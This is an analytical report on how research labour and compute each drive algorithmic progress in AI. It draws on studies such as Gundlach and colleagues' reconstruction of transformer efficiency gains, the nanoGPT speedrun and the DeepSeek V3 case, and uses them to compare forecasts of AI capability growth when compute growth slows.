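All these calculations need a starting point. One critic imagines a laboratory with today's chips and a single researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a median employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in Bob's world could set γ at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only six times as fast as Bob. But real laboratories, staffed by ordinary people, make progress far more than six times as fast as Bob would.

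Bob couldn't keep his existing chips busy, so another chip would be worth almost nothing to him and γ would be close to zero. If γ were 0.01, the limit would be 100,000 times his speed. The objection wrongly assumes that his world has a balanced mix of labour and compute. Real laboratories pay very high prices for both chips and researchers, which suggests that neither input is close to useless. The limits in the table therefore hold despite this objection if the spending shares are a fair guide to γ.

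In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland develop a similar idea with three imaginary companies. Each has the same total compute, equal to running 10 million Nvidia H100 chips for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | similar to a leading laboratory | all world-class |

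Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if slower and weaker staff slow progress that much, faster and better staff should speed it up about as much. He expects AutomatedCorp, a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person, to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times.

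Greenblatt and Lifland allow for the difficulty of using many researchers at once. They count both the fivefold difference in staff between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and the fiftyfold difference between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp as roughly a threefold change in effective labour. Combined with the change in speed, effective labour rises by about 150 times from each company to the next, before accounting for the quality of the researchers.

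In the Cobb-Douglas case with γ at 0.5, research is about 12 times faster at NormalCorp than at SlowCorp, and about 12 times faster again at AutomatedCorp, close to Greenblatt's guesses. But if ρ is −0.4 and NormalCorp has a balanced mix, SlowCorp is 36 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is only 4 times faster. Someone can therefore agree that SlowCorp would do badly and still expect little speed-up from AutomatedCorp. The comparison with SlowCorp supports a large speed-up only if labour and compute are fairly good substitutes, which is the point in dispute.

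Greenblatt and Lifland recognise this possibility and compare it to growing wheat. With 100 times less water, a farmer would harvest far less, but 100 times more water would hardly help. They doubt that AI research is at such a point, because it would be a coincidence if the returns to faster thinking ran out at human speed. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than us would see NormalCorp as we see AutomatedCorp, and they would be wrong to expect little from it.

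Companies choose their mix of staff and chips when they divide their budgets, so a balanced mix is less of a coincidence. But they can't control how fast people think, and Greenblatt and Lifland note that paying more does not get them much faster or much better researchers.

Their better argument is historical. The compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012. Suppose research labour grew a thousandfold over that period, so compute per unit of labour rose 10,000-fold. If ρ were −0.4 and compute made up 65% of research costs today, that share would have been about 99% in 2012. But experiments were cheap then and researchers were the main expense, so strong complementarity between labour and raw compute does not fit this history.

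More researchers may still be unable to make up for a shortage of large experiments. A reader's reply to the LessWrong forum version of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* argues that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models did not grow with compute, so they could have been scarce all along. The reader suggests that extra compute would probably have stopped helping if nobody had been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet.

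The disagreement is then mostly about whether researchers need large experiments. Josephson likewise writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the debate over runaway software progress depends on whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones.

### What researchers expect

People who run experiments every day should have some idea of how much they could do with fewer chips, but there is little systematic evidence. The survey of eight researchers covered the quality of staff. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed researchers about automating their work. Most expected AI systems that could solve existing tests of engineering tasks to speed up research significantly. This suggests they don't think compute already prevents extra engineering labour from helping, but it doesn't show how large the gains would be.

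The closest thing to a direct answer is a forecaster's guess, based partly on informal poll questions, that researchers with a tenth of their compute would progress about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. The earlier worked example used this guess. It implies a γ of 0.4 only if the Cobb-Douglas form is right, since a γ of 0.29 with a ρ of −0.4 also fits.

Asking about ten times more researchers wouldn't distinguish the Cobb-Douglas version from the version with complements, because both predict a fourfold speed-up. Asking about a hundredth of the compute would do better, since research would be 6 times slower in the Cobb-Douglas version and 10 times slower in the version with complements. But few researchers could reliably tell those two slowdowns apart by imagining them.

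### What a controlled trial would vary

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much the researchers improve algorithms. Estimating σ would also require varying labour, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Randomisation would separate the effect of the inputs from the quality of the ideas, which isn't possible with company records.

A trial would need large differences in labour or compute between teams. With γ at 0.5, doubling labour raises research input by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 46% if it is 2. Luck in which team has a good idea would easily hide such small gaps. Ten times the labour raises research input 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold or 4.3-fold for the same values of σ. A useful trial might give some teams ten times as many people as others and, separately, some teams a hundred times as much compute.

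Each team would try to reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed score. The experimenter would then test their methods on a model larger than any team had enough compute to train, so that a trick that works only in small models would not count as progress. The trial would have to last long enough for teams with few chips to change how they work, and the experimenter would have to stop them from borrowing discoveries from better-equipped teams.

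Cunningham and colleagues accept that this would be expensive. They suggest replacing some or all of the human researchers with AI systems, which would make it cheaper to repeat the trial many times, though the results might not hold for people or for later models. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help estimate γ and the parallelisation penalty, but they would help little with σ, because doubling is too small a change.

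Ho and Whitfill warn that even a well-designed trial might not answer the most important question, which is whether a method still works in the largest models. Testing that requires training such a model, and few organisations have enough compute to do so.

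## How much algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute?

Algorithmic progress can depend on large-scale compute in two ways. First, researchers may need a lot of research compute, because some ideas show their benefit only in large experiments. Second, an idea found in small experiments may save far more compute in large models than in small ones. Its full benefit then depends on training compute, so measured progress keeps rising as training runs grow, even if nobody discovers anything new.

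### Why a gain can grow with the model

Developers track a language model's training by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls as training compute rises, towards a floor that reflects how unpredictable text is. With T for training compute, a simple curve describes this well:

loss = floor + a · T^(−b)

A new method that lowers a without changing b saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the method raises b, the curve becomes steeper and the proportion saved grows as compute increases.

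In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT fitted this curve to two designs. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which was common before 2017, reads text one piece at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, handles all the pieces of a passage at once, and nearly all current language models use it. For an early version of the transformer, the fitted curves are:

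LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 · T^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 · T^(−0.089)

The gain at a given amount of compute comes from taking the transformer's loss at that amount and solving the LSTM's equation for the compute it needs to reach the same loss.

| Transformer's training compute (operations) | Loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.7 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14× |
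| 10^19 | 3.4 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 130× |
| 10^22 | 2.7 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300× |

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute roughly doubles its advantage. Only the first row is close to the sizes that the researchers trained, so the other two rows depend on the curves staying straight on logarithmic axes well beyond those sizes.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers simply trained larger and larger transformers of the same design, measured efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who attributes the 63% to researchers is crediting them with the effect of bigger training budgets.

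This may explain a puzzle Ho raises in his newsletter for Epoch AI. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, have fairly similar designs. Yet they came out almost six years apart, and if efficiency improved by 10× a year, Ho's best guess, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in that time.

Forecasters usually assume that capability depends on effective compute, A · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative, min(A, T) · T, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000 under either formula. If researchers then raise A to 1,000 on the same hardware, capability rises to 100,000 under the usual formula but stays at 10,000 under the extreme one.

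They also give a reason to doubt that past data would apply to a world with fixed compute. Perhaps researchers found methods that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more incentive to look for methods that make good use of small training runs. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change.

### Rebuilding eleven years of gains

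Epoch AI's 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions were responsible. They took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how this changed the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Replaces | Compute saving |
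|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the model's parameters | An older rule, stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Encoding with fixed waves | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU, an older function | 1.17× |
| Recent schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

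Multiplying such figures together overstates their combined effect. When the researchers reverted four components at once, they expected a difference of 3.55× but found 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the original. Parts from the same period work well together, so reverting only one does extra damage.

At this small scale, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. The researchers then multiplied this by estimates from other studies for three improvements they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The total is about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

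To look for the rest, they trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs in a similar range. The early and modern transformers had almost the same slope (b = 0.089 and 0.093), so the smaller improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any size. The LSTM's slope was much shallower.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a frontier training run in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360×:

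| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Change from LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |

The second row reflects a change in advice about how to use extra training compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of it on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase the amount of training text about as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from published formulas rather than by training models. This saving also grows with scale in large models.

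Both changes depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, the researchers estimate a total gain of perhaps 20×. Over eleven years that is about 1.3× a year, compared with 2.1× a year at the frontier.

The total is very uncertain. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% larger or smaller, with the measured loss at 10^16 operations unchanged, the gain would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930×. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. The gap might narrow if both were tuned equally carefully.

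Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence for scale dependence conclusive, whereas Ho finds it suggestive but doesn't want to rely too much on one paper that extrapolates this far. Ho's caution seems right about the size of the effect, but the difference in slope is clear in the measured range, and Ho points to similar changes of slope in reinforcement learning. However, he also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence cannot easily explain.

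The gain depended on both the transformer and the extra compute, so dividing it between them is somewhat arbitrary, and the 88% is not compute's share of the credit. Without the transformer, the extra compute would have gone into LSTMs and achieved much less, but the transformer would have been only a modest improvement without that compute. Researchers invented the transformer once, and its measured advantage kept growing for years afterwards.

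### Can researchers find large gains in small models?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide algorithmic advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances give similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent advances give large gains in big models but help little, or even do harm, in small ones.

From published results, they classify the transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 20× to 50×. They put mixture-of-experts designs (7× to 11×) and sparse attention (about 5× to 7×) in the same group. Sparse attention lets each piece of text draw on only some of the earlier pieces. Their compute-independent group includes rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a model at a steady size. Each of these two has a gain of about 1.7×.

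They then tested some of these methods in nanoGPT, a compact open-source version of GPT-2, at two sizes. A gain below 1 in the table means the method needed more compute than the unmodified model to reach the same loss. Multi-query attention shares part of the attention calculation to save memory, and FlashAttention reorganises that calculation to suit the chip.

| Method | Their classification | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
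|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as the researchers expected, but neither showed a gain. The compute-independent methods had a combined gain of 3.5× in the smaller model, but this fell by almost half when the number of parameters roughly doubled. If that trend continued, these methods would soon stop helping as models grew, so they would not really be compute-independent.

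The tests are too limited to establish such a trend. The researchers stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although they say full training of the standard model takes about 600,000. A method that speeds up early training may do less later. Some of the reported gains also conflict with the reported losses. At the larger model size, both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. If the losses are correct, the gains from these methods grew more with model size than the table shows.

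The classification of particular methods is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed much of the same literature on mixture-of-experts designs and estimated a gain of 2× or less, which they treat as the same at every scale.

Josephson, who worked on the nanoGPT tests, argues that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate compute-dependent advances, which account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in the history he surveyed. If he is right, AI systems that do research on a fixed stock of chips would struggle to find the most important advances.

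But evidence that an advance helps at scale doesn't show that researchers needed large-scale compute to discover it. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often first identify compute-dependent ideas in small experiments. The transformer is the best example. According to their figures, the larger of the original models took 2.3 × 10^19 operations to train and performed about as well at translation as a combination of older models that took 1.2 × 10^21. At the price Davidson quotes for a standard chip, the transformer run would cost about $64. Its inventors could see a large advantage immediately, even though most of the eventual gain came from models that nobody could yet afford to train.

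The Chinchilla result took much more compute to discover. DeepMind's researchers trained over 400 models, some with more than 16 billion parameters, to find the right balance between model size and the amount of training text. The two largest gains in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues therefore took different amounts of compute to discover.

Small experiments can also reveal a change of slope. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's steeper curve with models of under 30 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight older chips. A lab could try each new idea at several small sizes and choose the one with the steepest curve, even if another idea did better at every size tested. This is easier in hindsight, and Gundlach and colleagues already knew that the transformer scaled well. For an unfamiliar idea, a slight difference in slope might come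 from poor tuning or disappear in larger models.

Davidson points out that progress continued while near-frontier experiments became rarer. Josephson replies that "small" experiments have become large. Leading laboratories can test ideas on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which may be enough to show that a method improves with scale. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hundred of them perform 2.4 × 10^22 in a week, about a thousand times as many as it took to train the larger version of the original transformer.

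This reply is plausible, and it weakens the case that progress depends on frontier-scale experiments. If mid-sized experiments are enough, a laboratory with fixed hardware can run many of them, and good researchers can choose them well. Research compute would still matter a great deal, but labour could replace more of it than the pessimistic estimates of σ imply.

### A contest on eight chips

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants use eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text, which is roughly the level of the smallest GPT-2. The first efforts, in June 2024, took 45 minutes. Contestants have since reduced the time to under 3 minutes, a speedup of more than 15×.

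One of the main improvements was Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model's parameters during training. Contestants also adopted rotary encoding, limited how far back the model looks in the text, and did some of the arithmetic at lower precision. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, attributes nearly all of the gains to using fewer operations. The contest therefore measures algorithmic efficiency fairly well, even though it is scored in minutes.

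METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, counted four records credited to AI agents by April 2026, so people made most of the progress. In July, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues report comes from interviews with contributors. If every 1% had cost that much, a 15-fold gain would have cost just under $700,000 in labour. The true total is probably lower, because early improvements tend to be easier to find.

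The experiments are cheap compared with the labour. A three-minute run on eight chips uses 0.4 chip-hours, which costs between $0.60 and $1.20 at the prices Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5. Even if a contestant needed 500 runs to find a 1% improvement, the runs would cost at most $600, or about a fifth of the combined spending on labour and compute. A forecaster could therefore model this contest by counting people, with only a small error.

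The contest also supports the argument about directed technical change. In their small models, Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of only 7.9× from replacing a design common in 2012 with a modern one. Contestants trying to improve a small model found a larger gain in much less time. The comparison is partly unfair, because a contest can reward tricks that suit one dataset and one target, and the starting point may have been easy to improve. Still, progress in small models may have been slow before 2023 partly because few people were trying to speed them up.

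The contest doesn't test research with fixed compute, though, because its rules limit the hardware only for official runs. Contestants can run as many other experiments as they can afford, and those experiments became 15 times cheaper as the record fell. Contestants could also borrow ideas that other researchers had developed on much larger budgets, including rotary encoding.

The record times also can't show whether the improvements help in the largest models, so each one needs separate tests at larger sizes. Muon seems to have passed such tests. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies that found little change in the slope of the scaling curve, which means Muon's proportional advantage stays about the same as models grow. But the contest selects ideas that help at one small size, so a contestant would discard an idea that slowed down the contest's small model even if it would greatly improve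 a model a million times larger.

### What DeepSeek's final run leaves out

DeepSeek trained its V3 model under American export controls that limited its access to advanced chips. Sanderson and colleagues report that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.84 million chip-hours on the more powerful H100, about 11 times as many.

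DeepSeek published the main methods behind V3, including a mixture-of-experts design, compression of what the model stores about earlier text, and lower precision for some of the training arithmetic. It is less clear how much each contributed. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that mixture-of-experts designs save at most a factor of 2, most of the difference came from something else. Some of the difference may reflect better data or Meta's choice of a conventional design. Lower precision saves time on a chip without reducing the number of operations.

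The 2.788 million hours cover only the final run, not the compute DeepSeek used to develop these methods. If the final run took 12% to 23% of DeepSeek's research and development compute, as final runs did at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek used another 10 to 20 million chip-hours on experiments and other development.

DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an interest in saying so, but a company with excellent researchers and plenty of money would be unlikely to complain about a lack of chips if it could easily make up for it by hiring more staff.

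The case does show that talented people can make a large difference. DeepSeek trained V3 with a fraction of the chip-hours that another company had used for a comparable model about half a year apart. Scarce compute may even have pushed DeepSeek's researchers towards methods that use less of it. But V3 is large, with 671 billion parameters, and Josephson argues that its most important methods work best at scale. V3's success is therefore poor evidence about what researchers could achieve with only small experiments. To learn how much DeepSeek's researchers depended on research compute, we would need the company's records of the runs before the final one.

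### Better data

Better data could explain much of the progress that new designs and larger models don't. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge (2025) objects to calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress", because much of it comes from better training data. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages. They now select and rewrite text for the tasks they care about, and generate some of it with other models.

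Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with public materials. They chose a representative model recipe and dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations from different years using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Improving the data, from a collection of pages linked on Reddit to a far larger, carefully filtered sample of the web, gave a 12× gain, while improving the recipe, from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2, gave 3.7×.

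These two gains would multiply to 44× if they were independent. But Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. The gains from data and design therefore seem to overlap, much as the improvements to the transformer did. Other work suggests a smaller contribution from data. In a study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, although one newer dataset reportedly gave a gain of 10×.

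Patel and Han warn that their models are very small, which may exaggerate the value of data. A small model has little capacity, so its developers have to choose its text carefully, while a large one can still benefit from a lot of mediocre text. Small models may also understate the value of better designs. Many design improvements stop large training runs from failing or running out of memory, which saves nothing in a model small enough to train without trouble. The 12× and 3.7× could therefore be quite different at the frontier.

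Distillation relies on data that is valuable because someone else has already used the compute needed to produce it. In Ho's example, DistilBERT learned from the outputs of a larger model, BERT, and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation.

Whether data counts as a separate input to research depends on how developers improve it. To build a better filter, a researcher thinks of a rule for choosing pages, trains several models on different selections and compares them. That takes labour and research compute, just like a change to the model's design. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same public archive of web pages, so the gain they measured came largely from filtering. That gain may also be hard to repeat. Cunningham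 and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost, because there is only so much to remove from a fixed stock of text.

Developers buy other improvements by paying doctors and programmers to write examples, licensing private archives, and ordering practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. These costs are not included in researchers' salaries or spending on experiments. Ho puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars, and reports that Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion. If bought data has been improving models quickly, a forecaster who counts only researchers and research compute will credit researchers and compute with gains that came from the data. Patel and Han did not test this kind of data, so their 12× figure can't be used to estimate the size of that error.

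## How do forecasts change when compute drives progress?

A model that counts only salaries and one that also counts research compute give different forecasts once labour and compute stop growing in the same proportion as before. In the worked example, research labour grew 1.6× a year, research compute 4× and algorithmic efficiency 3×. With labour as the only input, r is 2.34, but with both inputs and a compute share (γ) of 0.4, it is 1.31.

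### Slower compute or faster hiring

If a chip shortage cut the growth of research compute to 2× a year while hiring continued as before, the salary-only model would still predict that efficiency triples every year. In the model with both inputs, research input would grow 1.75× a year (1.6^0.6 × 2^0.4) instead of 2.31×, so efficiency would grow about 2.1× a year (1.75^r).

Now suppose that compute keeps growing 4× a year but labour growth rises to 2.56× a year, as much as it previously grew in two years. The salary-only model then predicts two years' worth of the old progress each year, so efficiency grows 9× a year. In the model with both inputs, research input grows 3.06× a year and efficiency about 4.3×. The extra researchers still speed up progress, but by less than in the salary-only model, because compute growth hasn't risen to match.

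These are the rates on the new steady path, which takes time to reach. On the day compute growth slows, the laboratory still has every chip it had the day before, so research goes on at the same speed. A year later, it has half the compute it would otherwise have had. The idea production function implies that the growth rate of efficiency adjusts like this:

(1/g_A) · dg_A/dt = λ · g_E − β · g_A

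When g_E falls, the right side becomes negative, and g_A declines until it reaches the steady path, r · g_E, where the two terms cancel. The example's labour figure already includes the parallelisation penalty, so λ is 1 and β is 1/1.31, or 0.76. The table shows how much efficiency grows in each year after the change.

| Change | Model | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | New steady path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
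| Compute growth falls from 4× to 2× | Salaries only | 3× | 3× | 3× | 3× |
| | Both inputs | 2.7× | 2.4× | 2.2× | 2.1× |
| Labour growth rises from 1.6× to 2.56× | Salaries only | 3.8× | 5.8× | 7.4× | 9× |
| | Both inputs | 3.4× | 4.0× | 4.2× | 4.3× |

Slower compute growth takes about 11 months to have half of its eventual effect on the growth rate. With λ at 0.5 and the same r, it would take 22 months. After five years of slower compute growth, efficiency has risen 65-fold in the model with both inputs and 243-fold in the salary-only model.

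A forecaster could need several years of efficiency data to tell which model was right. The predictions for the first year of faster hiring are 3.8× and 3.4×, and published estimates of past progress differ by far more than that.

### A forecast with compute as the only input

Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite simplification and count only experimental compute. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

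In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and on a steady path efficiency grows r times as fast as experimental compute. They assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute. If 1% more effective compute always lengthens the horizon by e per cent, then:

growth rate of time horizon = e · (1 + r) · growth rate of R&D compute

The 1 in brackets stands for larger training runs and the r for better algorithms. Both contributions shrink in proportion when compute growth slows, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues don't need separate values of e and r to make a forecast. They divide past growth in OpenAI's time horizon by past growth in its R&D compute, then apply that ratio to future compute growth. They ignore the transition because they calculate that half of it is over within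 months when inputs grow this fast.

One test of whether e is constant compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them should come mostly from compute. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. Correcting for models whose size and amount of training text were out of balance raised this to 95%. The estimate of e was about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the feasible tasks about 2.8 times as long.

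This is reasonable evidence that larger training runs lengthen the horizon in a regular way, though Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and saw some levelling off at the top. The test holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show that they improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. That part of the forecast depends on the assumption about inputs. The historical trend doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI's staff also grew quickly over the same years.

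More recent measurements also suggest that the time horizon is not strictly proportional to compute. In January 2026, METR put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, less than half the earlier figure of seven months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× in both 2024 and 2025, with no matching acceleration. New ways of training models to reason may have contributed to the faster doubling, and the forecast does not account for such discoveries separately.

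Whitfill and colleagues base future compute on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, which imply that compute keeps growing at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because systems reach any given task length later at 80% reliability, so more of the remaining progress happens after compute growth slows. The faster recent trend probably makes the calendar dates too late, and it would also shorten the delays if systems reached these milestones before the slowdown.

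The delays also depend on the assumption that the slope is constant. When Whitfill and colleagues let the benefit of extra compute diminish, as the levelling off suggests it might, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

In an appendix, they add researchers. They give labour a weight of 0.67 in research input, so γ is 0.33. They set r at 0.95 and assume that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. Halving the growth rate of compute then cuts the growth rate of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, even though labour has twice the weight of compute, because training compute affects the horizon directly, whoever discovers the algorithms, and staff growth was too slow to contribute much.

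The appendix therefore supports the forecast for the horizon better than the assumption about algorithms. With the same values and R&D compute growing 4× a year, halving compute's growth rate would reduce the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by only about 30%, compared with 50% if compute were the only input.

### Counting compute twice

Many forecasts multiply a trend in physical compute by a trend in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, for example, adjusts physical compute for algorithmic progress and compares the result with an estimate of the compute human-level AI would need. Multiplying the two trends is correct, but it is an error to change the compute trend without also changing the algorithm trend.

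If training compute in the worked example also grows 4× a year, effective compute grows 12× a year. Measured in logarithms, 56% of that growth comes directly from larger training runs. The other 44% comes from better algorithms, with 29% due to research compute and 15% to research labour. A forecaster who attributes all algorithmic progress to researchers would therefore credit them with 44% of the growth, almost three times the correct share.

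If both kinds of compute then slow to 2× a year, the forecaster lowers the compute trend but still extrapolates the algorithmic gains that came from the earlier, faster compute growth. The next table shows the steady paths.

| Input to algorithmic progress | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Fall in the growth rate of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 3× | 6× | 28% |
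| Labour and compute, γ = 0.4 | 2.1× | 4.2× | 43% |
| Compute only | 1.7× | 3.5× | 50% |

Treating the two trends as independent also gives the top row. If we allow for the transition, effective compute grows about 7,800-fold over five years in the top row and about 2,100-fold in the second.

Slower growth in the size of training runs would also directly reduce measured efficiency gains, because designs such as the transformer save more compute at larger scale. This effect would come sooner, since it doesn't depend on new discoveries. *GATE* acknowledges that its single measure of effective compute doesn't capture how an improvement's value varies with scale.

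The same mistake can appear in arguments that better algorithms will make up for a lack of compute. In an older report, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected more efficient hardware and algorithms to offset only part of a slowdown in the growth of computing power. Algorithms would offset even less if the slowdown also affected the compute that researchers use.

Algorithmic progress can also drive spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better algorithms open up new uses for AI, which makes compute more valuable. If research disappoints, investors could then order fewer chips, which would slow research further. Forecasts that treat compute and algorithms as independent trends leave out this feedback.

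### How long compute can keep growing

Projections of compute growth are hard to compare because they describe different quantities. All the estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, mainly from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *AI scaling*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | about 5× | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
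| World stock of AI computing power | about 3× | 2025 |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | about 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | about 4× | to the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | about 3× | as of November 2026 |

None of these is research compute, though OpenAI's total is probably the closest. OpenAI's compute could grow faster than the world's stock of chips because OpenAI started with a small share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the whole industry's.

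If growth in research compute slowed to the industry's rate, the slowdown would be milder than in the worked example. If research compute grew 3× a year instead of 4×, the model with both inputs would predict efficiency growth of 2.6× a year. If it grew 2.5× a year, the rate for new chips, the model would predict 2.3×.

Electricity may be the most visible limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that on current trends the largest training runs in 2030 will each need 4 to 16 gigawatts. That is two to eight times the 1.9 gigawatts that all of OpenAI's data centres had together at the end of 2025. Even so, according to the report, energy use could keep growing at current rates for several years.

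It also estimates that, although a new factory takes three to five years to build, chip production could support training runs in 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Current trends require only 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited production of AI chips in 2025.

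Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is less optimistic. A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year between planning a project and seeing what it earns, which makes investors slower to fund the next step. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Since the newsletter was published in 2025, spending has grown faster than the 2.2× a year it assumed, but building times may matter more as projects get larger.

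The newsletter also points out that laboratories could keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two by moving compute away from other uses. If that compute came from experiments, research would slow down while training compute kept growing as before. Growth in training compute could also slow without researchers losing any compute, once training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs will reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

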